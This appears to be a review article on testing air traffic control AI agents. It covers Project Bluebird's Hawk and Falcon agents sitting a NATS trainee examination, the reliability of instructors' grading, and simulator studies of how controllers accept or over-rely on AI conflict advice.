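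The course follows UK law. The Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, sorts the legal requirements into training objectives, and a NATS document links each objective to how the college teaches and tests it. Carvell and colleagues took the objectives that the college tests in practical exercises and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors over about a year to decide which could apply to software. Their final list has 64 detailed criteria. Examiners of agents apply 39 in full and 3 in part, and ignore the other 22.

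Most of the ignored criteria concern talking to people. The only one of the ten communication criteria that still applies is transferring each aircraft to the next sector in good time. An agent doesn't have to use standard phrases, check that a pilot has read an instruction back correctly, or phone a neighbouring controller to solve a conflict. Because the twin accepts simultaneous messages, the agent doesn't have to decide which aircraft to call first. The assessment also excludes human factors and the written and oral examinations that test trainees' knowledge of law and equipment.

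Carvell and colleagues wanted to remove anything that complicated the engineering but wasn't part of the core task of keeping aircraft apart and moving them through the sector. That is reasonable for prototypes, but catching a wrong read-back is one of the ways controllers prevent accidents, so an agent that passed would have taken an easier examination than a trainee does. Keane and colleagues describe the assessment as "inspired by" the trainee course, which seems about right. The regulator has certified the course for people but not the machine version, and Carvell and colleagues say only that they will talk to the regulator about more formal arrangements.

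For the examination itself, each agent controls three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches, having first been through a briefing on which parts of the normal course don't apply, and writes a report that grades each competency on a four-point scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully achieved | No reservations |
| Mostly achieved | Some minor errors |
| Partly achieved | Significant errors and cause for concern |
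| Not achieved | Major errors, a lack of technique, or both |

A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor looks into every grade below the top one, usually forgives a small isolated error, and may fail a candidate who makes the same kind of error repeatedly. NATS expects human trainees to get mostly top grades.

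### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk is a rules-based agent. Its developers wrote the rules from interviews with experts, instructors' comments on the practice exercises, and training materials. A decision tree first applies rules that keep aircraft apart, then rules meant to shorten each flight's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance. A controller who watches a series of its clearances can still judge whether they look like parts of a plan.

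Falcon, the optimisation-based agent, plans each flight's path as a series of waypoints with a level at each one, and adjusts these plans with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm generates many variations of a plan, scores them, and generates the next batch close to the best ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for that aircraft's most efficient path. It then finds the aircraft that would get in the way, and the aircraft that interact with those, and optimises all their plans together. In busy traffic, one arrival could therefore make Falcon replan much of the sector, which takes computing time.

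### Results

Instructors examined both agents in January 2025 and a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

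Falcon did well in coordination because its optimiser considers only plans that meet the agreed exit conditions. It did worse than Hawk in controlling. Hawk's turns and level changes came from experts and looked familiar to the instructors, whereas Falcon chose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods the college teaches.

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels in two of the exercises. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to have it circle to lose height. The assessor also commented that Hawk seemed to know about conflicts but solved them with short-term plans that did not always consider the bigger picture. Hawk's developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and changed the logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached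 its agreed exit level. The assessor also saw Hawk moving aircraft early to make room for later climbs and descents, and keeping them at safe intermediate levels until a further climb or descent was clear.

The safety comments are harder to date. Falcon's must be from January, since Carvell and colleagues report no other examination of it. Falcon had no losses of separation, but it did not ensure safety in several situations. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but it issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. Carvell and colleagues do not say whether the comment on Hawk is from January or August. If it is from January, there is no published count of Hawk's safety errors after the revision. If it is from August, Hawk still failed to ensure separation six times in an hour and a half of traffic after seven months of work. For Hawk's other round, they report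 no loss of separation, but they also do not say that none occurred.

### Why safe-looking traffic failed on safety

The college expects trainees to ensure separation, so that aircraft would stay apart without another instruction, and not merely to maintain it.

In a hypothetical case, two aircraft are 40 miles apart and flying towards each other, each covering 8 miles a minute. One needs to climb from FL300 to FL340, and the other needs to descend from FL340 to FL300. An agent clears both to change level at the same time. If each climbs or descends at 2,000 feet per minute, they pass through the same level after one minute, when they are still 24 miles apart. They reach their new levels after two minutes and pass each other half a minute later, 4,000 feet apart vertically, so the log shows no loss of separation.

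At 1,000 feet per minute, the same clearances fail. The aircraft reach the same altitude after two minutes, when they are 8 miles apart, and have only 375 feet of vertical separation when they are 5 miles apart. If the second pilot misses the call, the first aircraft climbs to FL340 and meets the second head-on.

A trainee could avoid this by clearing the first aircraft only to FL330 until the two had passed. Another taught method is to turn both aircraft first, so that their paths stay at least 5 miles apart, and then exchange their levels. The assessor described Hawk's unsafe clearance as one "with retrospective headings applied", which probably means that Hawk gave the level change before the turns that made it safe. In that order, a radio failure between the two instructions would have put the aircraft in danger.

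An automatic count misses such mistakes in the examination exercises because the aircraft behave so predictably. An agent can rely on the expected climb rate without consequence. The instructor has to imagine what else could have happened, so the grade depends heavily on human judgement. Rerunning Hawk's six doubtful situations with the twin's variable aircraft would show how many become losses of separation. Carvell and colleagues plan to design open exercises with that kind of variation.

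One failure every 15 minutes is a high rate. If only one in a hundred led to a loss of separation in real traffic, the agent would cause such a loss about once every 25 hours.

A training tool without an instructor might not detect this. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator that grades trainees automatically. It scores safety by checking the distance between pairs of aircraft against minima of 3 nautical miles and 500 feet, and it gives trainees a set time to correct a conflict before they lose marks. An agent that maintains separation but doesn't ensure it would get full marks for safety on this kind of measure. The rule as stated also counts a violation when either minimum is broken, so it would penalise two aircraft safely stacked 1,000 feet apart. Presumably the software works differently from the description.

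The safety result also makes the project's own summary look generous. Hawk earned satisfactory marks in three of the four competencies, which Pepper and colleagues say puts it close to a passing grade. But the fourth, safety, is the one the others depend on, and the only one in which neither agent has ever had a satisfactory mark. Pepper and colleagues also cite these examinations as evidence that current agents are nearing human controllers' proficiency in routine scenarios, but a narrow failure in a trainee's first simulator examination is weak support for that claim.

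### Was the computer too slow?

Richard Cannon of NATS gave another explanation for part of the January result in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air traffic providers. He said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could run in real time during the examination. The agent responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon concluded that its method was sound and that the problem was processing power. He said the team would make the code faster and examine the agent again later in the year.

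Cannon did not name the agent, and neither Falcon nor Hawk fits his account well. Falcon is more likely, because it plans whole flights and optimises many of them together, which is slow. But Falcon got a satisfactory mark in coordination, the competency closest to teamwork. Hawk failed coordination and retook the examination that year, but it doesn't plan beyond the next clearance, and its developers changed its logic as well as its code. If Cannon meant Falcon, the promised second attempt either did not happen or remains unpublished.

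Even if limited processing power explains the agent's poor grades for planning and safety, it only partly excuses them. Controllers also have too little time to think of everything, and part of their skill is finding a safe plan in time to use it. An agent that needs ten minutes to find an excellent answer to a conflict two minutes away has not solved it. Faster computers may fix this and are easier to get than a better method, so it is worth testing whether processing power is the cause. The team could stop the simulated clock whenever the agent needs to think, record the run, and have instructors grade the recording at normal speed. If the grades for planning and safety rise to satisfactory, processing power was the problem. Cannon mentions analytical results that support his diagnosis but gives no figures.

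More computing time might not improve safety. An optimiser that assumes aircraft will fly exactly as planned can search for an hour and still choose a plan that fails when a pilot responds late.

### How far instructors agree

Because the assessment depends heavily on instructors' judgement, Carvell and colleagues checked whether different instructors would grade the same run similarly. They replayed 19 half-hour runs in the twin, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently. The mean Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's *W* was 0.64.

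Spearman's correlation compares two instructors at a time. Each instructor's grades put the runs in order from best to worst. If *d* is the difference between the two ranks that a run receives, and there are *n* runs without ties, then:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if both instructors put the runs in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The published figure is the average over pairs of instructors.

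Kendall's *W* covers the whole panel at once. For each run, one adds up the ranks that all *m* instructors gave it. If they agree, the best run collects a very low total and the worst a very high one. If they disagree, the highs and lows cancel and all the totals come out about the same. *W* is the spread of the totals divided by the largest spread possible:

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. *W* runs from 0 to 1.

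These look like two pieces of evidence, but each can be calculated from the other. Rescale every instructor's ranks so that their variance is 1. The variance of the totals is then *m*, from the instructors' own variances, plus the average correlation *ρ̄* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Under perfect agreement it would be *m*². Dividing one by the other gives:

*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ̄*) / *m*

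With seven instructors and an average correlation of 0.59, *W* is (1 + 6 × 0.59)/7, or 0.65. With eight instructors it is 0.64, the published value. The formula is exact only without ties, and a four-point scale produces many ties, but *W* and the average correlation clearly carry the same information. *W* is higher only because of how it is calculated. Even if the seven instructors' rankings were unrelated, the expected *W* would be about 0.14.

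Carvell and colleagues conclude that the instructors agreed strongly. They shuffled the instructors' scores at random many times, and the real agreement figures lay well outside the range that shuffling produced, so the agreement is not due to chance. However, this test does not show that the agreement is strong, because instructors who had all trained at the same college and agreed only slightly could produce the same result.

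Squaring the correlation shows that one instructor's ranking accounts for only about 35% of the variation in another's. Averaging would make the grades much more reliable. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, the mean grades of seven instructors would correlate at about 0.91 with those of another seven. "Strong agreement" is therefore a fair description for a panel of seven, but only one instructor watches each run in the examinations, so "moderate" would be more accurate there. The assessor can correct for an unusually harsh or lenient report by reading its reasons, but can't easily correct for something the instructor failed to notice.

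A rank correlation also ignores severity. If one instructor grades every run exactly one step lower than another, their correlation is perfect, although they may disagree about who passes. Carvell and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation for agreement, which does account for severity, and report that it gave a similar result, but they don't print the value. They also plotted how far each instructor's grades were from the most common grade for that run, and most were close. Some closeness is guaranteed, because the instructors' own grades determine which grade is most common. Seven people choosing at random among four grades would match the group's most common choice about 46% of the time.

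The correlation also depends on how much the runs varied in quality. If some were excellent and others terrible, instructors would have found them easy to rank, and the correlation would be higher than for a set of candidates who were all near the borderline. Agreement matters most for borderline candidates, but nineteen runs are too few to examine the borderline ones separately.

### Could instructors tell agents from trainees?

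Carvell and colleagues found no appreciable difference in how consistently instructors graded people and software. They do not say whether the instructors knew which runs were the software's. The instructors did know in the examinations, because the briefing explains what an agent is not expected to do.

Even without labels, an experienced instructor could probably have told an agent from a trainee in many cases. Trainees speak to one aircraft at a time, while an agent can instruct several at once, and Falcon's paths do not look like anything the college teaches. Procter and colleagues later showed the two agents to working controllers. One complaint they recorded, which the controllers called "over controlling", was that Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own route.

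Correctly guessing which runs are the agents' matters only if it changes the instructors' grades, which it might do in either direction. An instructor might distrust software, or might forgive an odd turn because the project is at an early stage. The reliability figures cannot reveal a bias that all the instructors share. Such a bias would raise them, because if every instructor marked the agents down by one grade, they would agree more on which runs belonged at the bottom.

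Project Bluebird could easily ask each instructor, after grading a run, whether a person or a program had controlled it. It could also space out the agents' clearances in the replays, as if they had been sent over a single radio frequency. The same instructors graded trainees and agents in the same simulator, so the existing study could already show whether the trainees got better grades. Carvell and colleagues report how consistent the grades were, but not this comparison.

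### The case for a human examination

The main advantage of this examination is that people outside the research set the standard. Researchers who write their own test are tempted to make it suit their methods. An agent controlling Medway faces difficulties that instructors designed for people, without considering what would suit an optimiser. The same examination works for agents built in different ways, because the instructor judges only how they control the traffic.

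The examination also produces feedback that developers can use. A count of three missed exit levels would have shown that something was wrong with Hawk. From the written comment, the developers also learned which remedy a controller would have tried. They changed the agent, and the next assessor saw the difference. This is probably the best evidence so far that the method works, whether or not the examination can certify anything.

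Other fields have also used human examinations to test AI, for similar reasons. Carvell and colleagues cite work that tested language models on the US medical licensing examination and the bar examination. They point out that those are written tests, whereas controllers work in an environment that keeps changing. A language model that passes the bar examination has shown considerable legal knowledge, but nobody can assume that it would also do the parts of a lawyer's job that the examination leaves out because examiners assume human candidates can do them.

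### The case against

A human trainee who passes can also understand a frightened pilot, notice that a display has frozen, and say "I'm not sure". The college doesn't have to test these abilities separately in every exercise, but software may lack any ability that isn't tested. The omissions from Machine Basic Training are therefore more serious than they would be for a person, particularly the omission of communication and human factors, where examiners would look for these abilities.

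NATS (2026) reported in April that Ofsted, the English education inspectorate, had found that nearly all the apprentices at NATS's college progress to training with live traffic. That finding reflects the whole programme, including selection and teaching, so it doesn't isolate the value of the examination, but it gives NATS reason to think that its trainees are ready for the next step. No AI agent has passed the examination, so nobody knows what a pass would predict about an agent's later performance.

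People also improve in ways that examiners can watch. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes a test for job applicants that grew out of Project Bluebird's research. Applicants control simulated traffic in several short runs, and assessors give them feedback between runs and note how well they use it. NATS wants evidence that the applicant can learn, because that will matter more in training than a perfect first attempt. Neither Hawk nor Falcon learned from the instructors' comments. Their developers read the comments and changed Hawk over seven months, so the better grades in August partly reflect the developers' work.

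Three half-hour runs are too few to measure a low failure rate. Instructors can also judge an agent's method only in the situations that arise, so they won't see how it handles a radio failure or thunderstorm unless an exercise includes one. Hawk may handle crossing traffic well at the junctions in these exercises but have no rule that works at others.

Both rounds also seem to have used the same three exercises, and by August Hawk's developers had read the January reports on them. The changes that Carvell and colleagues describe, such as detecting conflicts earlier, are general and would probably help in any sector. But the August grades can't show how much of Hawk's improvement was general and how much was specific to those exercises. Running the January and August versions on three new exercises would measure the general improvement.

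New exercises would not remove the problem of multiple attempts. If an agent has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits five versions, each with the same independent chance, has a 67% chance of at least one pass. Reporting only the pass would badly mislead readers, so whoever runs such an examination should publish every attempt, as Project Bluebird has apparently done so far.

Because NATS has to keep the exercises secret, outsiders can't check the results or use the exercises to examine their own agents. Carvell and colleagues promised an open sector of similar quality with its own set of test scenarios. That would let other groups use the method, but any developer could train an agent on the published scenarios. A fair comparison would still need an independent body to keep some exercises secret.

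Finally, the examination tests an agent that works alone, which is not how anyone expects to use one soon. The Alan Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the project aims to see how far an independent controller can get, then turn to more realistic uses in the short and medium term, such as decision support. Marc Thomas of NATS added that testing autonomous agents might encourage regulators to think about higher levels of automation. These are good reasons to test an agent alone, but one that passes could still be a poor adviser if controllers can't follow its safe plans in the time they have. An agent that fails the examination because it sometimes doesn't ensure separation might still be a useful adviser to a controller who reliably notices.

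### After August 2025

NATS does not appear to have published another round of examinations since August 2025, or a second attempt by Falcon. Of the five mature agents that Pepper and colleagues count, only these two have published grades.

In another, less formal evaluation, Procter and colleagues had controllers think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon in a simulated sector. A display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a chosen flight. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, but the controllers thought it hardly counted as traffic. At that speed, the gap shrinks by one mile every five minutes, so a pair 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the separation minimum.

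This is compatible with the examination results, because an agent can give too much attention to a slow catch-up that any controller would ignore and also climb an aircraft through another's level without first making sure of the turn. In both cases it misjudges the risk. However, the sessions were not an examination. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no grades to compare with those from 2025.

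*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another agent from the project, which deals directly with the problem the other two failed on. Mallard is rules-based and tests every plan in the digital twin before acting on it. Every few seconds it simulates up to an hour ahead, including cases with different winds, pilots who respond slowly, and a communication failure in which every aircraft follows its last clearance for 15 minutes. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in all these cases, which is close to a computed version of the instructors' definition of ensured separation. When Mallard finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions from a list that experts helped to write, and simulates the whole sector again to check whether the solution has caused a new conflict elsewhere.

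In the head-on example, Mallard should reject the simultaneous level change because one of its simulated pilots would respond late. Whether it rejects every such clearance depends on which cases it simulates. An instructor can ask about a case the simulation left out, such as "what if he climbs slowly?"

Kent and colleagues have so far tried Mallard in simplified scenarios and discussed its behaviour with controllers, and Carvell and colleagues intend to examine it when it is mature. Its results may not be comparable with Hawk's, because Mallard works in airspace with parallel lanes 3.5 miles either side of each route's centre line. Two aircraft flying towards each other can each move into the lane on their left and pass 7 miles apart. Hawk and the human trainees had to create that space by choosing a heading for each aircraft and deciding when to turn it back. If Mallard takes the examination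 in a version of Medway with lanes, the examination will not test whether it can do this.

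## Experiments with controllers using AI advice

How well an advisory tool works depends on what controllers do with its advice. They can take it, alter it, ignore it, or stop looking for conflicts because they expect the tool to find them. To see which happens, researchers have controllers use the tool in a simulator and compare the results with those of the same controllers using no tool or a different version.

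### The usual design

In a typical experiment, between ten and thirty controllers volunteer for a few hours each. They begin with practice runs, since early improvement may only mean that they are getting used to the simulator. Each then works short scenarios under every condition in turn, for example with no tool, with a tool that marks conflicts, and with one that also proposes solutions. Using the same people throughout helps because controllers differ so much. If one habitually leaves 10 miles between aircraft and another leaves 6, a comparison between two groups of eight may mostly reflect who was in which group.

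The order of the conditions matters too. If everyone works without the tool first and with it second, practice could explain an improvement and tiredness could explain a decline. Researchers often use a Latin square to deal with this. With three conditions, a third of the participants take them in the order ABC, a third in the order BCA and a third in the order CAB, so each condition comes first, second and third equally often. The square doesn't remove every order effect, because B comes straight after A in two of the three orders and never straight after C. If the tool in condition A makes a bad mistake and leaves people suspicious, that will hurt B's results more than C's. Using all six possible orders would remove this imbalance.

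Each condition also needs the same conflict, because an easier one could make a tool look better. Controllers remember traffic, so researchers disguise the repeats by rotating the map and renaming the aircraft and waypoints. Rotating the earlier crossing example 90 degrees clockwise makes EAST1 fly south and NORTH1 fly east. With the new names, few people would recognise it, although every distance and closing speed is the same.

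Rotation only works in an invented sector, since a real one has a fixed shape and fixed routes. In an invented sector, controllers can't use the knowledge of a particular sector that they use at work. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, point out that controllers have to train and qualify on each sector before they may control it.

### What researchers measure

The simulator's log provides the most objective measures: whether the controller accepted each piece of advice, how quickly they decided, how close the aircraft came to each other, and how far the aircraft strayed from their routes. The controller's state of mind is harder to measure.

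For workload, many studies use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a run, the participant rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. In the full version they also go through all 15 pairs of these scales and choose which of the two contributed more to the workload. If a scale has rating *r* and wins *w* of its comparisons, the overall score is:

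workload = Σ(*w* × *r*) / 15

If a controller rates time pressure at 80 and chooses it in all five comparisons that include it, that scale adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the overall score.

A questionnaire given at the end of a run can miss three frantic minutes in an otherwise calm half hour. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) catches such peaks because controllers rate their workload every few minutes during the run, from 1 (underused) to 5 (overloaded). Answering adds a small task, and overloaded controllers may ignore the prompt, so researchers should count the missing answers as well as average the rest.

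Situation awareness means knowing what the traffic is doing and what it will do next. To test it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the controller can't predict and blank the screen. They ask which aircraft are in the sector, which are climbing and which two will come closest in the next five minutes, then check the answers against the simulation log. One criticism is that SAGAT partly tests memory, because a controller who forgets a callsign when the screen goes blank may need only half a second to find it when the screen is on. In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers leave the display visible and time the answers.

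Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire, which can miss how a controller's trust in a tool varies with the situation. Someone who trusts a conflict detector completely in level cruise and hardly at all in a steep descent can't express this with one rating from 1 to 7. Procter and Rouncefield watched and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. The controllers had learned, from experience and from colleagues, in which unusual cases a tool needed checking. When in doubt, they compared it with their other tools, and they were trained never to base a decision on tools alone. Recording when controllers check a second source before acting would be more informative than a single rating.

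### MUFASA: advice from oneself

In the early 2010s, a SESAR project called MUFASA studied whether controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so the researchers used recordings of the controllers' own work in its place. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early summary, and Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the details.

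Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were working en route controllers, three were near the end of their training and one worked in the tower. They had an average of two and a half years of experience. In the first week, each solved conflicts by hand in sixteen short scenarios, made up of four scenarios in four rotated versions each. All the aircraft flew at FL290 in still air, and the simulator ran at four times real speed. When a controller clicked on an aircraft, a ring appeared around it with the unsafe headings in colour.

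The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into "automated" advice. In the last week, the same controllers worked the same traffic, and in each scenario they were shown a solution to the planned conflict that was presented as a computer's. Half the time it was the controller's own earlier solution. Otherwise it was a colleague's, which also worked but differed in the choice of aircraft, the type of clearance or the direction of the change. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

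Controllers accepted 192 of 256 of their own solutions (75.0%) and 145 of 256 of their colleagues' (56.6%). They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. The simulated traffic ran at four times real speed, so it moved as far in 5 seconds as real traffic does in 20.

These totals don't quite match the description of the method. Sixteen people with sixteen aided scenarios each would have received 256 pieces of advice, but the results include 512. Presumably each person went through the set twice, once with advice that lapsed after 15 seconds unless accepted and once with advice that took effect unless rejected. Westin found no difference between these two settings and combined them.

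The most surprising result was that controllers rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports 61 rejections rather than 64, which is still about a quarter.) They might have disliked advice from a machine or from anyone, misunderstood the display, or wanted something different the second time.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) with fourteen Swedish participants, nine trainees and five experienced controllers. Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Ten of the fourteen solved it the same way every time, but the standard was generous because a participant had to meet only one of the researchers' four definitions of "the same way".

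Westin later analysed all the project's data and found that controllers were fairly consistent about whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but inconsistent about whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. The Shannon experiment had matched its advice on such details, including the direction of the turn, so many of the replays were probably not what the controller wanted that day. This seems to be the best explanation for most of the rejections, although nobody has tested it directly.

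The follow-up experiment also tested for a bias against machines. The five experienced controllers were told that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no variation to analyse. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice attributed to a human as somewhat safer and more like their own solutions, though the advice was the same in both conditions.

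The trainees accepted matched advice 14 times out of 18 and unmatched advice 12 times out of 18. Westin and colleagues say this replicates the Shannon result, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Eighteen pieces of advice per condition are too few to confirm the effect or cast much doubt on it. Even if the true effect were as large as at Shannon, a simple comparison would need roughly 100 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

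### MAHALO: learned styles and explanations

The next SESAR project, MAHALO, finished in 2022 and used machine learning instead of replays. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them. These controllers were far more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

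Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise an agent that did the routine work and proposed a turn whenever it found a conflict. The proposal came from one of three models. One imitated that particular controller, another imitated the group, and the third was designed to avoid losses of separation with the smallest possible detour, regardless of controllers' habits. The amount of explanation also varied. The controller saw the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the safe and unsafe options, or the heading and diagram with a sentence that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations of model and explanation in two conflicts, one with tracks at 68 degrees to each other and one at 134 degrees.

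The controllers could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, or make a larger change. Those in Sweden could also reject it. After each response, the simulator paused so that the controllers could say how much they agreed with the advice.

| Site and conflict | Which advice did controllers agree with most? |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised, ahead of both personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference |
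| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

Personal advice never ranked first outright. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the personal advice, which was modelled on them. They changed the planned passing distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles in the optimised advice and 1.62 in the personal advice.

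Two features of the experiment probably explain much of this. Six solutions to each conflict were too few for a neural network to learn one person's style, so the researchers built the personal advice themselves from whatever patterns they could find, though most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimised model also differed between the sites. In Italy it acted early and aimed to have the aircraft pass about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than 10. The contrast between the sites is therefore weak evidence of any difference between Italian and Swedish controllers.

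Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "has demonstrated that personalization helps". Some of the Swedish results support this, but the claim is too strong for the study as a whole. Their narrower finding about passing distance is more convincing. At each site, they compared controllers whose usual passing distance was near the optimised model's target with those whose distance was further from it. The first group mostly responded better. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, the median change to the planned distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 miles in the other.

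Some of these significant results may still be flukes. The design allows 84 comparisons (seven measures, three amounts of explanation and four combinations of site and conflict). Eleven were significant, while chance alone would produce about four.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance, though acceptance was slightly lower with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that when an explanation states the passing distance, controllers who prefer a different distance can see at once that they disagree, which they can't see from an arrow alone.

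*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another paper from the project, had sorted AI tools by whether they do what the controller would do and whether the controller understands why. A tool the controller understands is "perfect" if it does what the controller would do and "peculiar" if it doesn't. The experiments suggest that controllers may reject peculiar advice because they understand it, and may be right to. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should help controllers make informed decisions, whether or not that makes them accept more advice.

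To test such an explanation, an experiment needs to include some deliberately wrong advice. A useful explanation would make controllers more likely to accept sound advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. MAHALO varied how well the advice suited each controller but does not appear to have planted unsafe advice, so it could not measure whether explanations helped controllers reject it. According to *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

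### Why acceptance does not show that advice is correct

Controllers at Shannon rejected about a third of the advice, although all of it solved the conflict and the researchers had told them it would. In Sweden, two people agreed with the statement that they had accepted advice despite disagreeing with it. Whether a controller accepts advice is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality, or even of the controller's opinion of it.

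A tool's overall acceptance rate can badly mislead. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 95 are sound and 5 would cause a loss of separation. One controller accepts all of them, while another rejects the 5 dangerous ones and also 20 sound ones out of personal preference. The acceptance rate is 100% for the first controller and 75% for the second, but only the first loses separation. A study should therefore include both sound and unsound advice and report the acceptance rate for each separately.

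Controllers also accept advice more often in heavy traffic. At Shannon, acceptance was 57.0% in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic. The difference between how much controllers agreed with their own solutions and with their colleagues' was about half as large in heavy traffic. Westin suspects that time pressure led controllers to decide before they had fully evaluated the advice. If so, they are most likely to accept a tool's mistakes when the sector is busiest and mistakes are hardest to correct.

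Matching advice to a controller's style could make this worse. Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. A tool that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, which that controller is the least likely person to notice.

### When the tool is wrong

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) is one of the standard studies of tool failure. Experienced American controllers used a conflict-detection aid in simulated "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. In the first experiment, the aid worked properly, improving the controllers' performance and reducing their workload. In the second, it was unreliable, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict when they had no aid.

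Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to future air traffic management*, studied how twelve controllers responded to two kinds of error by an automated aid in half-hour scenarios. With a reliable aid, the controllers found conflicts faster and more accurately than by hand. When the aid missed conflicts, the controllers detected only 25% of them, and when it gave false alarms they detected 50%. The likely mechanism is that people look for conflicts less when they expect a tool to alert them. This doesn't depend on free flight, which was never introduced in the form used in these studies.

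Good average results can hide this. Suppose controllers working by hand find 95% of conflicts. A tool finds 99%, and controllers who rely on it find a quarter of those that it misses. If *r* is the share that the tool finds, the share found by the two together is:

*r* + 0.25 × (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.99, the controller and the tool together catch 99.25% of conflicts. Out of 1,000 conflicts, they miss between 7 and 8, whereas the controller alone would miss 50. The tool is clearly worth having, and an experiment would show a large benefit. But the controller's chance of noticing each of the ten conflicts that the tool misses has fallen from 95% to 25%.

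The benefit disappears if *r* drops below about 93%. If unusual winds or a faulty software update reduce it to 80% for an afternoon, the controller and the tool together miss 150 conflicts in 1,000, three times as many as the controller would miss alone. Controllers can go back to searching by hand if they know the tool has become less accurate, so it is very important that the tool can detect this and display it.

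Some later results are more encouraging. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, from 2016, tested a tool that both detects conflicts and proposes solutions. Its 24 participants, apparently not working controllers, performed better and had less work with the tool than without it, even when it was sometimes unreliable. They trusted it less after its errors but kept relying on it about as much.

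The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because the tool failed in a different way. In this experiment, the unreliable tool gave advice that led to a secondary conflict, either soon or after a longer interval. The participants had just dealt with one of the aircraft involved, so they had a reason to be watching it. Controllers have no such reason when a tool gives no warning of a conflict. Testing a tool that gives poor advice therefore can't replace testing one that gives no warning.

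Missed conflicts are hard to study. A tool that misses one conflict in 100 might not miss any in a whole day's experiment, so researchers have to plant the failures. If they plant one in every five conflicts, participants soon learn to double-check everything, which they would not do with a tool that had worked for a year. The first failure is the most realistic test, and each participant can take it only once. If 3 controllers out of 12 notice the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 5% to 57%. Narrowing that to 10 percentage points either side would take around 70 controllers, more than twice as many as MAHALO analysed.

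### Projects from 2025 and 2026

Recent European projects have moved from tools that give single pieces of advice to tools that share the work. CODA, a SESAR project that ended in February 2026, developed an assistant that moves tasks between the controller and the machine as conditions change. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presented its evaluation and placed the project at the second of nine levels of technical maturity, so it is still far from being ready for use in a control room.

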